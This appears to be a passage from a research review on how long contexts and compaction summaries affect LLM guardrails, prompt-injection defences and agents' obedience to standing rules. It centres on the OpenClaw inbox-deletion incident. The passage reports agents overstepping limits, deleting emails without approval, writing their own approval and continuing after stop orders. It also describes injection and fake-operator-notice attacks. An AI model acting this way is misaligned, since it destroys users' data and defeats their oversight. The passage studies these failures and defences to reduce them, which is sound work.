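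A detector can produce this pattern by labeling every passage safe, as ShieldGemma-9B did at the longest length. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B did much better, though its detection rate still fell from 83.7 to 68.9 percent. Four of the guardrails also gave many answers that the scoring program could not read, up to 40 percent at the longest length. *LongGuard* counts these as errors, so part of the decline comes from unreadable answers.

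Detection fell from 85.4 to 67.5 percent when the text was lengthened by repeating the unsafe passage, which removes dilution. This drop of 17.9 points compares with a drop of 50.9 points when harmless text was added. Dilution therefore explains most of the decline seen with harmless text, though the test with repeated passages may understate the effect of length because each repeat gives the detector another chance to detect the unsafe content.

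Another experiment comes close to testing compression. In six guardrails with inputs of 8,000 words or more, the researchers used a mask to control which text the model could attend to:

| Visible text | Inputs flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Everything | 47.8% |
| Only the unsafe passage | 70.2% |
| The same amount of random filler | 24.0% |

A perfect selector would therefore have helped these detectors considerably, and a selector that missed the passage would have hurt them. The detectors also flagged nearly a quarter of the inputs when they were given only harmless text (last row), which suggests that some of the flags are false alarms.

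These tests used harmful content, but an injected instruction may look harmless. For example, a filter for violence or crime would not catch a request to give a paper a high score. *INFUSE* found that classifiers made for chat safety did poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's environment. It also found an association with the length of the agents' runs, but did not vary length in a controlled way.

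Detectors designed to catch injected instructions also have trouble with long documents. In *LongPIBench*, two of them missed every attack and another flagged every clean document. Geng's group found that two detectors flagged all clean inputs, while Meta's Prompt Guard flagged none of them but missed 50 to 99 percent of the attacks.

An obvious remedy is to check a document in small pieces and flag it if any piece looks suspicious. This counters dilution, but every piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of clean 256-word pieces, independently of one another, it will flag

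$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%$$

of clean documents with 32,768 words. In *LongGuard*, a version of this method that adjusts the size of the pieces to the length of the input raised a combined detection score from 64.9 to 82.0. It also raised the share of safe inputs flagged as unsafe from 16.9 to 29.4 percent. Liu, Jia and colleagues found the same trade-off for injected instructions, with smaller pieces giving fewer misses and more false alarms.

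The middle of a document may be the best place for an attacker to hide an instruction. In *LongGuard*, guardrails did worst on passages in the middle, by up to 31 points compared with the two ends in 16,000-word prompts. In *LongPIBench*, the answering models obeyed instructions in the middle about as readily as those at the end. But the two papers tested different models and different kinds of text, so confirming this would require testing guardrails and answering models on the same documents.

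### Finding the instruction by following it

*PISanitizer* is a defence designed for long inputs. It prompts a small model to follow any instructions in the document and identifies the words the model attends to most, without determining whether the document contains an attack.

The small model generates only one token, which is a word or piece of a word. For each token in the document, the program averages the attention that token receives across the heads in each layer and keeps the highest layer's value. It then smooths these values along the text and groups nearby peaks, because an instruction usually spans several neighbouring tokens. If the strongest group exceeds a threshold, the program deletes it. The program repeats this process up to five times in case the document contains several injections, and the answering model then reads the remaining text.

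Geng's group tested this on 100 inputs from each of six sets, covering questions, summaries, code and retrieval. With Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model, attacks succeeded in 27 to 100 percent of cases without the defence and at most 4 percent with it. The defended model did its original tasks almost as well as it did without an attack. On clean documents, the program deleted less than one token on average.

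The defence also did better than PromptArmor, which uses a large model to find the injection. When Geng and colleagues reimplemented PromptArmor with GPT-4o, one standard attack still succeeded in 24 to 75 percent of cases. The attack success rate originally reported for PromptArmor was below 1 percent, but it came from a different benchmark and possibly a different checking model, so input length may explain only part of the gap.

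Even an attacker who knows about the defence would find it hard to evade, because text that strongly compels a model to obey also tends to attract its attention. Geng's group tried six attacks designed to escape the defence, including some optimised by computer to attract little attention, and none succeeded more than 4 percent of the time. Documents with many legitimate instructions, such as manuals, might be a harder test, since the program looks for instructions of any kind and the six sets probably contain few.

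### What compression might do to an injection

*PISanitizer* deletes the text that attracts the most attention, whereas eviction policies such as H2O and SnapKV keep it. In one test, it cut attack success from 63 to 10 percent without telling the small model to obey the document, and to about 4 percent with that instruction. Injected text therefore often attracts a lot of attention even without the instruction, and an eviction policy based on attention might keep it while deleting the harmless text around it. The injection would then get a larger share of the attention.

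No published experiment seems to vary only the amount of eviction or sparse attention and measure whether models obey or notice injected instructions. The eviction study by Chen and colleagues comes close, but it compressed only the system prompt, which contained no attack. Ren's group tested whether selectors keep misleading cards, but those cards were false evidence, not commands.

The closest result comes from a defence that Phan's group built, also called MINE, which shortens the document before the model reads it. It splits the text into passages of about a sentence and keeps those that are relevant to the question and similar to one another, 40 of them for the long documents. Average attack success fell from 73–87 percent to 0.4–1.6 percent, and the models answered 81–89 percent of the questions correctly.

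Shortening a document can therefore remove most injected instructions without removing the answer. But the defence also includes an instruction to use only the evidence supplied, which may account for some of the improvement. Keeping 40 random passages would show how many injected instructions disappear simply because most of the text is removed.

An attacker can also imitate relevance to the question. With this defence, injections written to match the document's topic succeeded 4.8 percent of the time in the short documents and 23.2 percent in the long ones. The defence kept only 5 passages from the short documents, so the increase may come from the larger number of passages kept from the long ones as well as from length. In an ongoing conversation, the same kind of filter could also discard the user's own standing rules.

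Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, use compression as a barrier. One agent reads the untrusted text but can't carry out sensitive actions. A second agent can carry them out but sees only short hints from the first. Hu and colleagues limit the length of the hints because, in their experience, attacks on the strongest models need long injections. They also varied this limit and measured attack success and task performance.

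This tests how much text should pass between the two agents, but the barrier differs from ordinary compression because a model writes each hint for the next action and a separate detector can block it. An eviction policy has neither safeguard, and a summary that replaces an agent's history may pass on an instruction that an attacker aimed at the summariser.

Models with a fixed-size state are vulnerable to text designed to corrupt that state. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that injections succeeded more often after such text in Jamba-1.7-Mini, which combines state-space and attention layers.

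Researchers could run the missing experiment on eviction fairly easily by taking the 694 pairs in LC-Inj-SQuAD, adding an operator's warning, and raising the compression ratio in steps. At each step, they would check whether the model obeyed the injection and, in a separate run, ask it whether the document contained one. They would also need to record how much of the question, the warning and the injection remained in the cache, to tell whether the model had resisted the injection or compression had deleted it.

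## Experiments that replace the history with a summary

Long-running agents usually lose text through compaction rather than eviction. A standing rule then survives only if the summary includes it or the software keeps the original message.

### From full history to summary

Compaction begins when the context reaches a set size. For Anthropic's Claude models, the default is 150,000 tokens and the minimum is 50,000, according to *Compaction*, a page in Amazon's AWS documentation. Inspect, the model-testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compacts at 90 percent of the context window by default. OpenClaw, the agent software in Yue's incident, normally compacts when about 20,000 tokens of the window are left, and also after a model rejects an input as too long, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction behavior and settings*.

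The software then prompts a model to summarize the older history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints two of the prompts used for this. Anthropic's default calls for anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention rules. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, requires fixed headings, including "Constraints & Preferences". Developers can write their own prompt instead, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends this when the default summary drops something needed in a later turn.

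Recent text can bypass the summary. OpenClaw keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens word for word, and developers who use Claude can choose to keep recent turns. Neither option protects a rule given early in a long session. If the older history is too long for one request, OpenClaw's summariser receives only a sample of it: the newest messages, older user messages, the oldest messages and evenly spaced stretches of the rest.

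The agent restarts with the summary and whatever else the software kept. When the context fills up again, OpenClaw condenses the old summary together with the newer messages, so a rule missing from one summary will usually be missing from the next unless someone restates it. OpenClaw checks its summaries for structure, pending requests and exact identifiers, but its documentation lists no check for standing rules. Users can have it reinsert chosen sections of an instruction file after each compaction, but this is off by default.

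### The same request before and after compaction

To measure the effect of compaction, an experimenter needs rules that models reliably obey before compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) uses nine simulated workplace tasks built around such rules. Each session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request that the model can't carry out without breaking the rule. The request includes all the information the model needs, so a model that doesn't carry it out is probably obeying the rule. A program checks the model's action for the forbidden effect, for example by reading the recipient's address.

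Chen ran each task three times on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table covers three of these conditions and gives the share of episodes in which the model broke the rule. Each figure for a single model comes from 27 episodes.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | Rule, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
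| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Models that never received a rule did the forbidden thing 47 percent of the time, which is roughly the rate we would expect if compaction erased every rule. After compaction, models did it about two thirds as often. DeepSeek committed 16 violations after compaction and 10 when it had never received the rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule, but the difference could be chance.

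For five of the seven models, Chen also had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, and in 38 percent of the 315 where it didn't. These figures include episodes with hostile content in a document or tool output, which can bias a summary towards leaving out a rule.

Whether a rule survived is partly a matter of judgment. Three judges rated 81 of the summaries, and any two of them agreed on only 62 to 83 percent of them. One judge rated every summary as having lost its rule. The majority verdicts still gave almost the same result, with violations in 0 percent of episodes where the rule survived and 40 percent where it didn't.

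### Removing and restoring the rule

A model that writes careful summaries might also be a more careful agent, so this split doesn't prove that losing the rule caused the violations. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it read the full history of about 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 percent of the time when it read a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

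That is strong evidence about the cause, since the two summaries differed only in the rule. The full-history run also rules out length as an explanation at 5,900 tokens, but not in sessions of several hundred thousand tokens.

In another test, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the share of episodes with a violation, out of 15 for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
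|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test because it wrote good summaries. When it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in about half the episodes. The table shows that violations depend more on the summariser than on the agent, but Chen concludes that they don't depend on the agent at all. Averaged over agents, the violation rate ranges from 9 percent with GLM's summaries to 60 percent with DeepSeek's. Averaged over summaries, it ranges from 29 percent when Claude acts to 55 percent when DeepSeek does.

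Even GLM doesn't summarise reliably. When Chen switched to the summarising component of LangMem, a published software library, GLM broke the rule in 70 percent of 20 sessions and DeepSeek in 95 percent. A developer can't choose a safe summariser by model name alone, because the prompt and the surrounding software also affect what the summary keeps.

### Which rules compaction removes

Chen also varied where the rule appeared before compaction, using three models. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory, and 33 when it came from a tool. They did not increase when it was in a system message, which follows almost directly from the design because the software preserved that message instead of summarising it. The difference still matters in practice, because operators can put their rules in the system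 message, whereas someone in Yue's position usually gives instructions in the conversation.

The effect also depended heavily on the kind of rule. Five of the nine tasks used company rules that a model could not guess, such as writing only in English or spending no more than $100. Compaction raised violations of these rules by an average of 50 points, with increases ranging from 33 points for a rule about server regions to 67 for the language rule. The other four tasks used safety norms, and violations of those rose by an average of 6 points. Compaction caused no violations when the model was asked to disclose a customer's social security number or switch off audit logging.

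Models refuse requests like those because of their training, so developers who test compaction only with obviously dangerous requests could miss most of the problem. The headline figure of 30 percent also depends on the mix of tasks. With company rules alone, it would be about 50 percent.

The length of the summary also matters. As Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. The main test used a deliberately tight limit, so its result is a poor estimate of how often ordinary software loses a rule. But the test may also understate the problem, because its histories were short and real agents often compact more than once. In a separate test, violations rose from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction.

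Chen found that one compaction method prevented every violation without treating rules specially. It keeps the first turn and the most recent turns word for word. This worked because each session opened with the rule. The method would not preserve a rule that a user typed halfway through a session.

### Longer histories and ordinary prompts

Wang and colleagues avoided two of these weaknesses by using histories of about 100,000 tokens and the prompts that real products use. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", and added each one to the first user message of 50 histories. They did this for histories of agents using tools, agents doing research, and ordinary chats. They then used a judge model to check whether each summary still stated the rule. A person checked 50 of the summaries and got the same result as the model on all of them.

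| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

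The paper's headline figure, an average retention of 17 percent, is a poor guide to how a particular product behaves. It gives equal weight to the 18 results in the table and six more from two methods that don't write summaries. One of these methods keeps only the last five turns, the other deletes individual words, and both retained almost nothing. The open-weight summarisers averaged 9 percent, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50 percent even though its histories were more than twice as long.

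The chats are also an unusual test because Wang's group made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, with the rule in the first. A summariser might reasonably treat the rule as no longer relevant after that conversation, although it began with "For the rest of this session". The tool-use histories were made from about seven sessions each. Most of the research histories were single, unedited sessions, but the open-weight summarisers still lost at least 80 percent of the rules there.

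Retention was worse with longer histories. In the tool-use histories, it reached about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens, but no open-weight summariser kept more than 36 percent at 100,000. The summaries hardly grew. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss wrote 533 tokens about the shorter histories and 631 about the longer ones. The summariser therefore had to read more text and leave out a larger share of it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Chen's test with different word limits shows that lack of space alone can reduce retention.

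Rules near the end of the history survived more often. With gpt-oss and the Pi prompt, retention was 36 percent for a rule at the start of a tool-use history, 57 percent in the middle and 80 percent at the end. This differs from the U-shaped curve that Liu, Lin and colleagues found for facts. Wang's group think the rule's distance from the summarising prompt, which comes after the history, matters. Halving the history raised retention to 59 percent at the start and 70 percent in the middle, but only to 81 percent at the end, which supports this explanation.

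Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive by changing how they phrase it. With gpt-oss and Anthropic's prompt, a plainly worded rule survived in 9 percent of the tool-use histories. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 19 percent, introducing the rule as an important constraint raised it to 22 percent, and doing both raised it to 24 percent. Repeating a rule also helped, with most of the gain coming from the first ten repetitions.

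### Separating the summary's effect from the history's length

Wang's group measured behaviour as well as retention. After the history or summary, they asked the model a question with two possible actions, one of which obeyed the rule. A model can pick the obedient action without knowing the rule, so they corrected for this with a measure they call effective retention:

$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{restated}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

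Each $c$ is the share of answers that follow the rule. The baseline, $c_{\text{no rule}}$, is measured on full histories without the rule, and $c_{\text{restated}}$ is measured on summaries with the rule added just before the question. For gpt-oss on the tool-use histories, with Anthropic's prompt, the shares were 46.1 percent without the rule, 58.5 percent after compaction and 98.3 percent with the rule restated. Effective retention is therefore $(58.5-46.1)/(98.3-46.1)$, or 23.8 percent.

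The group also tested full histories that contained the rule, so the same formula can be used to calculate how much of the rule's effect is lost because of length, before any compaction. The table's middle column, which is not in the paper, gives the result. In every row, gpt-oss wrote the summary using Anthropic's prompt.

| Model that answers, and history | Rule in full history | Rule, then compaction |
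|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, tool use | 36% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b, research | 48% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b, chat | 19% | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B, tool use | 2% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, tool use | 2% | 13% |

In these tests, a rule at the start of a 100,000-token input had less than half the effect of a rule placed right before the question, even though it was still in the input. Compaction weakened the rule's effect further for gpt-oss. For the two smaller models, compaction improved obedience, although fewer than one in five summaries contained the rule. According to the attention arithmetic, compaction should improve obedience whenever the summary keeps the rule and removes the text that competes with it for attention.

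But part of the improvement may be an artefact. The method that deletes individual words kept none of the rules in the tool-use histories, yet its effective retention there was 7.5 percent. Shortening the history seems to make models choose the answer that follows the rule slightly more often, whatever the rule is. Measuring this shift would require summarising a history that never contained the rule and adding nothing afterwards.

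Another problem with the two-choice format is that it shows the model an obedient action that a working agent would have to think of itself. Wang's group therefore let gpt-oss write its own replies and tool calls for six of the rules. The model obeyed 73.4 percent of the time with the full history, 31.8 percent after compaction, and 27.8 percent without the rule. By these figures, the full history preserved about 63 percent of the rule's effect and compaction preserved 5.5 percent, compared with 42 and 11 percent in the two-choice questions on the same six rules.

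Compaction therefore looks considerably more harmful when tested with free actions than with two-choice questions. The exact figure is uncertain because the scores leave out replies that the judge could not classify. Depending on how those replies are counted, effective retention after compaction is between −9.4 and 8.5 percent, so the summary may have preserved none of the rule's effect.

### Rules that people wrote for real projects

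Invented rules in borrowed histories might be unusually easy to lose, so Wang and colleagues collected 126 rules from GitHub reports, where programmers describe faults and request changes. Each rule came with the full record, about 104,000 tokens long, of an agent that had worked on the request. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of the rules. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5 percent, because agents sometimes repeated a rule while they worked.

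Losing these rules seems to have made little difference to the answers. After compaction, the model chose the obedient action 80 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 98 percent when the researchers restated the rule. The method that deleted individual words kept under 1 percent of the rules and still scored 80 percent. A competent programmer might choose many of these actions without being told to, or the agent's earlier work may already have reflected the rule. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every agent had the rules from the start, so there is no work done without them for comparison.

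Summaries can also keep a much larger share of instructions than they did in these tests. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that summaries in real coding sessions kept 81 percent of users' rules. But the summaries omitted more than a third of the rules about how to work or what to leave alone, a category that includes Yue's rule.

### An inbox that is too large

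Wang's group also reconstructed Yue's situation with an agent based on gpt-oss-120b. They filled an inbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked the agent to suggest deletions but told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the history reached 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using the Pi prompt. A script then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. When the script repeated the rule in its first message after compaction, the agent deleted at least one email in 13 of 100 sessions.

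The 100 sessions are not independent, because the researchers made 20 summaries and ran five sessions from each, using a different phrase to continue each time, such as "Keep going." Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the rule. Of the 25 sessions that continued from those, 2 included a deletion, compared with 28 of the 75 that continued from a summary without the rule. This is the expected pattern if losing the rule caused most of the deletions, but the estimate is rough because only five summaries kept the rule.

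In the 13 sessions where the agent deleted emails after the reminder, it could still read the rule, so losing the rule can't explain those deletions. Length might have contributed, because the script gave the reminder only once and the context could then grow to 100,000 tokens again. The summaries may also have contributed, since at least one had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. A reminder not to act conflicts with a task changed in this way. In one session, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

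Before compaction, the agent was at an earlier stage of the job and had read less of the inbox, so it may have had less reason to start deleting. The experiment has no run that continues from the same point with the full history, which would show whether the agent would have waited. The model can read about 140,000 tokens, which leaves room for such a run.

### Pinning rules and extracting them

Wang's group tried the simplest repair, adding an instruction to Anthropic's summarization prompt to preserve every rule the user had set for the session. In the chat histories, the share of rules retained rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent with gpt-oss and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent with Qwen3. These are large gains, but the summaries still lost most of the rules.

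More reliable repairs do not depend on the summariser to preserve the rules. In Chen's version, called Constraint Pinning, the software stores each rule separately, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. The rules took up about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero in all seven models, including in the episodes with hostile content. Pinning did not make the models too cautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted requests, such as buying something below the spending limit, compared with 90 percent when the rule was only in the full history.

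In the experiment by Wang's group, the system had to identify the rules as well as keep them. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks whether the message contains an instruction meant to last. If so, it adds the instruction to a list, which the software attaches to the end of every later summary. The table compares this extractor with ordinary compaction, using results averaged over the summarisers tested.

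| Histories | Rules in the summary | Rules in the extractor's list | Obedience, summary only | Obedience, summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The list also moves each rule to the end of the context, where models follow it more reliably. Some of the improvement in instruction-following may therefore come from the rules' position rather than their retention. This is good for users, but it means the list also offsets some of the effect of context length.

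The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as a ban on sending emails, and losing these rules could do the most damage. It missed 12 percent of them on average and 17 percent in the chats, compared with 3 percent of preferences, such as a choice of metric units. It also reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in stored memory or a tool's output, two of the places where Chen found that rules disappear. Its retention score counts missed rules, but not passing remarks that the extractor wrongly stores as permanent rules.

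Chen's result of zero covers only rules that the software has already pinned, so it doesn't account for this problem of finding them. Chen acknowledges that the software can pin only rules it can quote, which excludes expectations that a user never states.

A pinned rule may also have too little effect. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) first tested SafeContext, which reserves space for rules and can repeat them near the end of the context, on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a limit of 260 tokens. The best versions of SafeContext raised the share of answers that obeyed every rule from about 3 percent, when old text was cut off, to between 6 and 7 percent, but they brought no overall gain over a well-structured summary. These models often disobeyed rules that were still in their context, so protecting the text could not help much.

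The current version of the paper drops SafeContext and tests what happens when the rules don't fit in the space reserved for them. In 25 of 48 test cases, software that pinned as many rules as it could left some out and called the model anyway, without a warning. Checking the size beforehand prevented this, but the software then had to stop. Chen had pinned a rule among 15 irrelevant ones and found no violations, but that experiment tested whether a model can pick out the right rule, not whether all the rules fit.

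Santos-Grueiro also found that a missing rule does not always lead to a violation. In 90 runs with other models, the rule was missing from the context or damaged 20 times, but no model proposed an unsafe action. The tool descriptions still contained hints about the policy in every run, so the models had another source for it. Chen's tasks contained fewer such hints, at least for company rules that nobody could guess.

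Changing a pinned rule is harder than keeping it. Wang's extractor adds new rules to its list and skips duplicates, but the paper describes no step for removing rules the user has withdrawn. The list would keep repeating the old rule, like the outdated reminders in Zhu and Yuan's test, and the agent would have to infer from the conversation that the rule no longer applies.

If agents accept rule changes that way, attackers can fake them. Chen placed a fake notice in the recent messages, written as if the operator had replaced the pinned rules, and violations rose from 0 to 17 percent. Labelling the pinned rules as impossible to override reduced this to 10 percent, but each test had only 60 episodes, so the difference is about 10 violations versus 6 and could be chance. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules outside the text that the model reads, so that nobody can impersonate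 them by writing a message.

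## What happens in working agents

In Chen's experiment, an agent broke a rule that was missing from its summary and obeyed the rule when Chen put it back. Working agents rarely leave such clear evidence, because each session happens once and the summary usually stays on the user's computer.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue described the incident on X on 23 February 2026. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that her post had close to 10 million views. According to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* in Tom's Hardware, her OpenClaw agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox. She told it to suggest deletions there and wait for her approval.

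Yue's screenshot, which Willison (2026) describes, shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

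Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* said it deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue's explanation, that compaction lost her instruction, fits the first deletions. She gave the instruction in the chat, which is the part OpenClaw summarises, and the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She may also have seen the compaction happen, because OpenClaw (2026) documents a notice and a counter for it. But neither the notice nor the counter shows what a summary left out.

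The first deletions could also have other explanations. The agent had been clearing out old mail elsewhere, so it might have extended that task to the new inbox. Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but wrote that she might have missed one and that this was "the part I haven't figured out yet".

The agent later admitted breaking Yue's rule, but that is weak evidence that it remembered the rule at the time. She had asked it to explain itself, and a model can apologise for breaking a rule it learned of only from the question.

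### Why the stop messages failed

A compaction before 6:00 cannot have removed messages that Yue sent afterwards. A second compaction during those minutes would probably not have removed them either, because OpenClaw keeps the most recent messages word for word.

The way OpenClaw handled incoming messages offers a simpler explanation. By default at the time, the software held messages that arrived during a run until the run ended, according to a copy of its documentation from January 2026 in OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026). With that setting, the model could not have read "Do not do that" until it had finished deleting.

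A few commands bypassed the queue and made the software halt the run itself. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the old list had "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", in addition to the command "/stop". The software ignored capitalization but required the whole message to match, so "stop" alone should have worked, while "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match.

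That fix added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", but one of its tests still required the software to ignore "do not do that". Version 2026.2.24-beta.1 added that phrase too, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but the expanded list covers all three of her orders.

OpenClaw has since changed the default too. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message sent during a run now reaches the model at its next step. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* says the message does not interrupt a tool call already in progress. If an agent starts one command that deletes emails in a loop, an objection that isn't on the stop list reaches the model only after the loop finishes.

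Yue's queue setting is not public, so the queue is only a likely explanation. The model may instead have read her messages and carried on, as Wang's laboratory agent sometimes did after a reminder.

### What the logs would show

OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session in which, according to OpenClaw, messages and compaction summaries are separate entries. The transcript on Yue's Mac mini could therefore settle much of the case:

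| What the transcript might contain | What would follow |
|---|---|
| No summary before the first deletion | Compaction did not cause the first deletions |
| A summary without the instruction to wait | Yue's explanation is plausible |
| A summary with the instruction | The model had the rule and broke it |
| Stop messages only after the last deletion | The model received them too late |
| Stop messages before further deletions | The model received them and continued |

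Even if the summary lacked the instruction, that would not prove the omission caused the deletions, because the agent might have deleted the emails anyway. To test this, someone could restart the agent from the saved summary many times, with and without the instruction. They would also need the instruction files as they were that day, in case one of them still included an instruction to be proactive.

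CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that neither the session logs nor a technical account from OpenClaw's developers is public. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, cited the case at the Mobile World Congress. Ahmed reports that she wants companies to provide audits that trace an agent's failure from end to end.

Similar incidents are hard to use as evidence for the same reason. Windows Central compares Yue's case with a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's code, but does not link that deletion to compaction. *Keeping Claude Code Refactors Consistent Across Long Sessions* (2025) describes a partial loss that would be easy to overlook. A rule to use modern async patterns everywhere except in certain old interfaces might be shortened to "use modern async patterns", without the exception.

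### Long tasks with many summaries

Salle and colleagues (October 2026) provide much better records, because they ran the agents themselves and kept every summary. They ran all four models in the same open-source agent software, OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have context windows of about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000.

The agents worked on tasks from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, they wrote code to reproduce the results of a research paper. In ProgramBench, they rebuilt a program that they could run, without seeing its source code. In PostTrainBench, they had ten hours on one processor to train a small language model for a particular test. The group used only a few tasks from each benchmark and ran each combination of task and settings twice.

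The group varied the number of summaries by setting the software to compact at context sizes between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, Opus compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 15 times and Codex 28 times. At the highest, none of them averaged more than 2. Gemini compacted once per run at most, so its results provide little evidence about compaction.

Opus and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whatever the threshold. Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above, but its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion for any model.

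These comparisons don't separate the effect of compaction from that of input length, because an agent that compacts later also works with longer inputs. Stable scores could mean neither matters much on these tasks, or that the two effects offset each other. The scores also leave out runs without a valid result, and the paper reports how often runs failed under each strategy but not at each threshold. For the models with million-token windows, the thresholds were 16 to 38 percent of the window, whereas most agent software compacts when the window is 90 to 95 percent full.

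The group also compared five compaction strategies at 160,000 tokens. The table gives their effect on PaperBench scores.

| Strategy | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes a summary | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| The same, and the software clears old tool outputs | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The same, and the software saves the full history to a file | Little change | Little change | About 0.24 |
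| The software removes older reasoning before the summary | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary | Little change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No strategy clearly beat the ordinary summary on any benchmark, not even the one that saved the full history to a file. Saving the history may also fail to protect rules, because an agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to search for it.

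### What happened to the rules

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message, so after compaction the agent can read them only if the summary restates them. OpenCode's summarising prompt includes an instruction to record constraints that should persist.

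Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary still stated each rule. A person who checked 110 summaries mostly agreed with it, and in 16 of the 21 disagreements the judge had been too generous. The real losses are therefore probably a little higher than these:

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.73 |
| Summaries missing at least one rule | 43% | 90% | 99% |
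| Summaries missing all three rules | 0% | 25% | 80% |

Averaged over the models, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Salle's group describe this as a loss that compounds, since each summary is based on the one before. But it compounds slowly. If every round independently lost a third of the remaining rules, the share left after ten rounds would be

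$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 1.7\%$$

The tenth summaries contained 36 percent of the rules. Between the first and tenth summaries, each round dropped an average of about 7 percent of the remaining rules, so a rule included in the first summary tends to persist in later ones.

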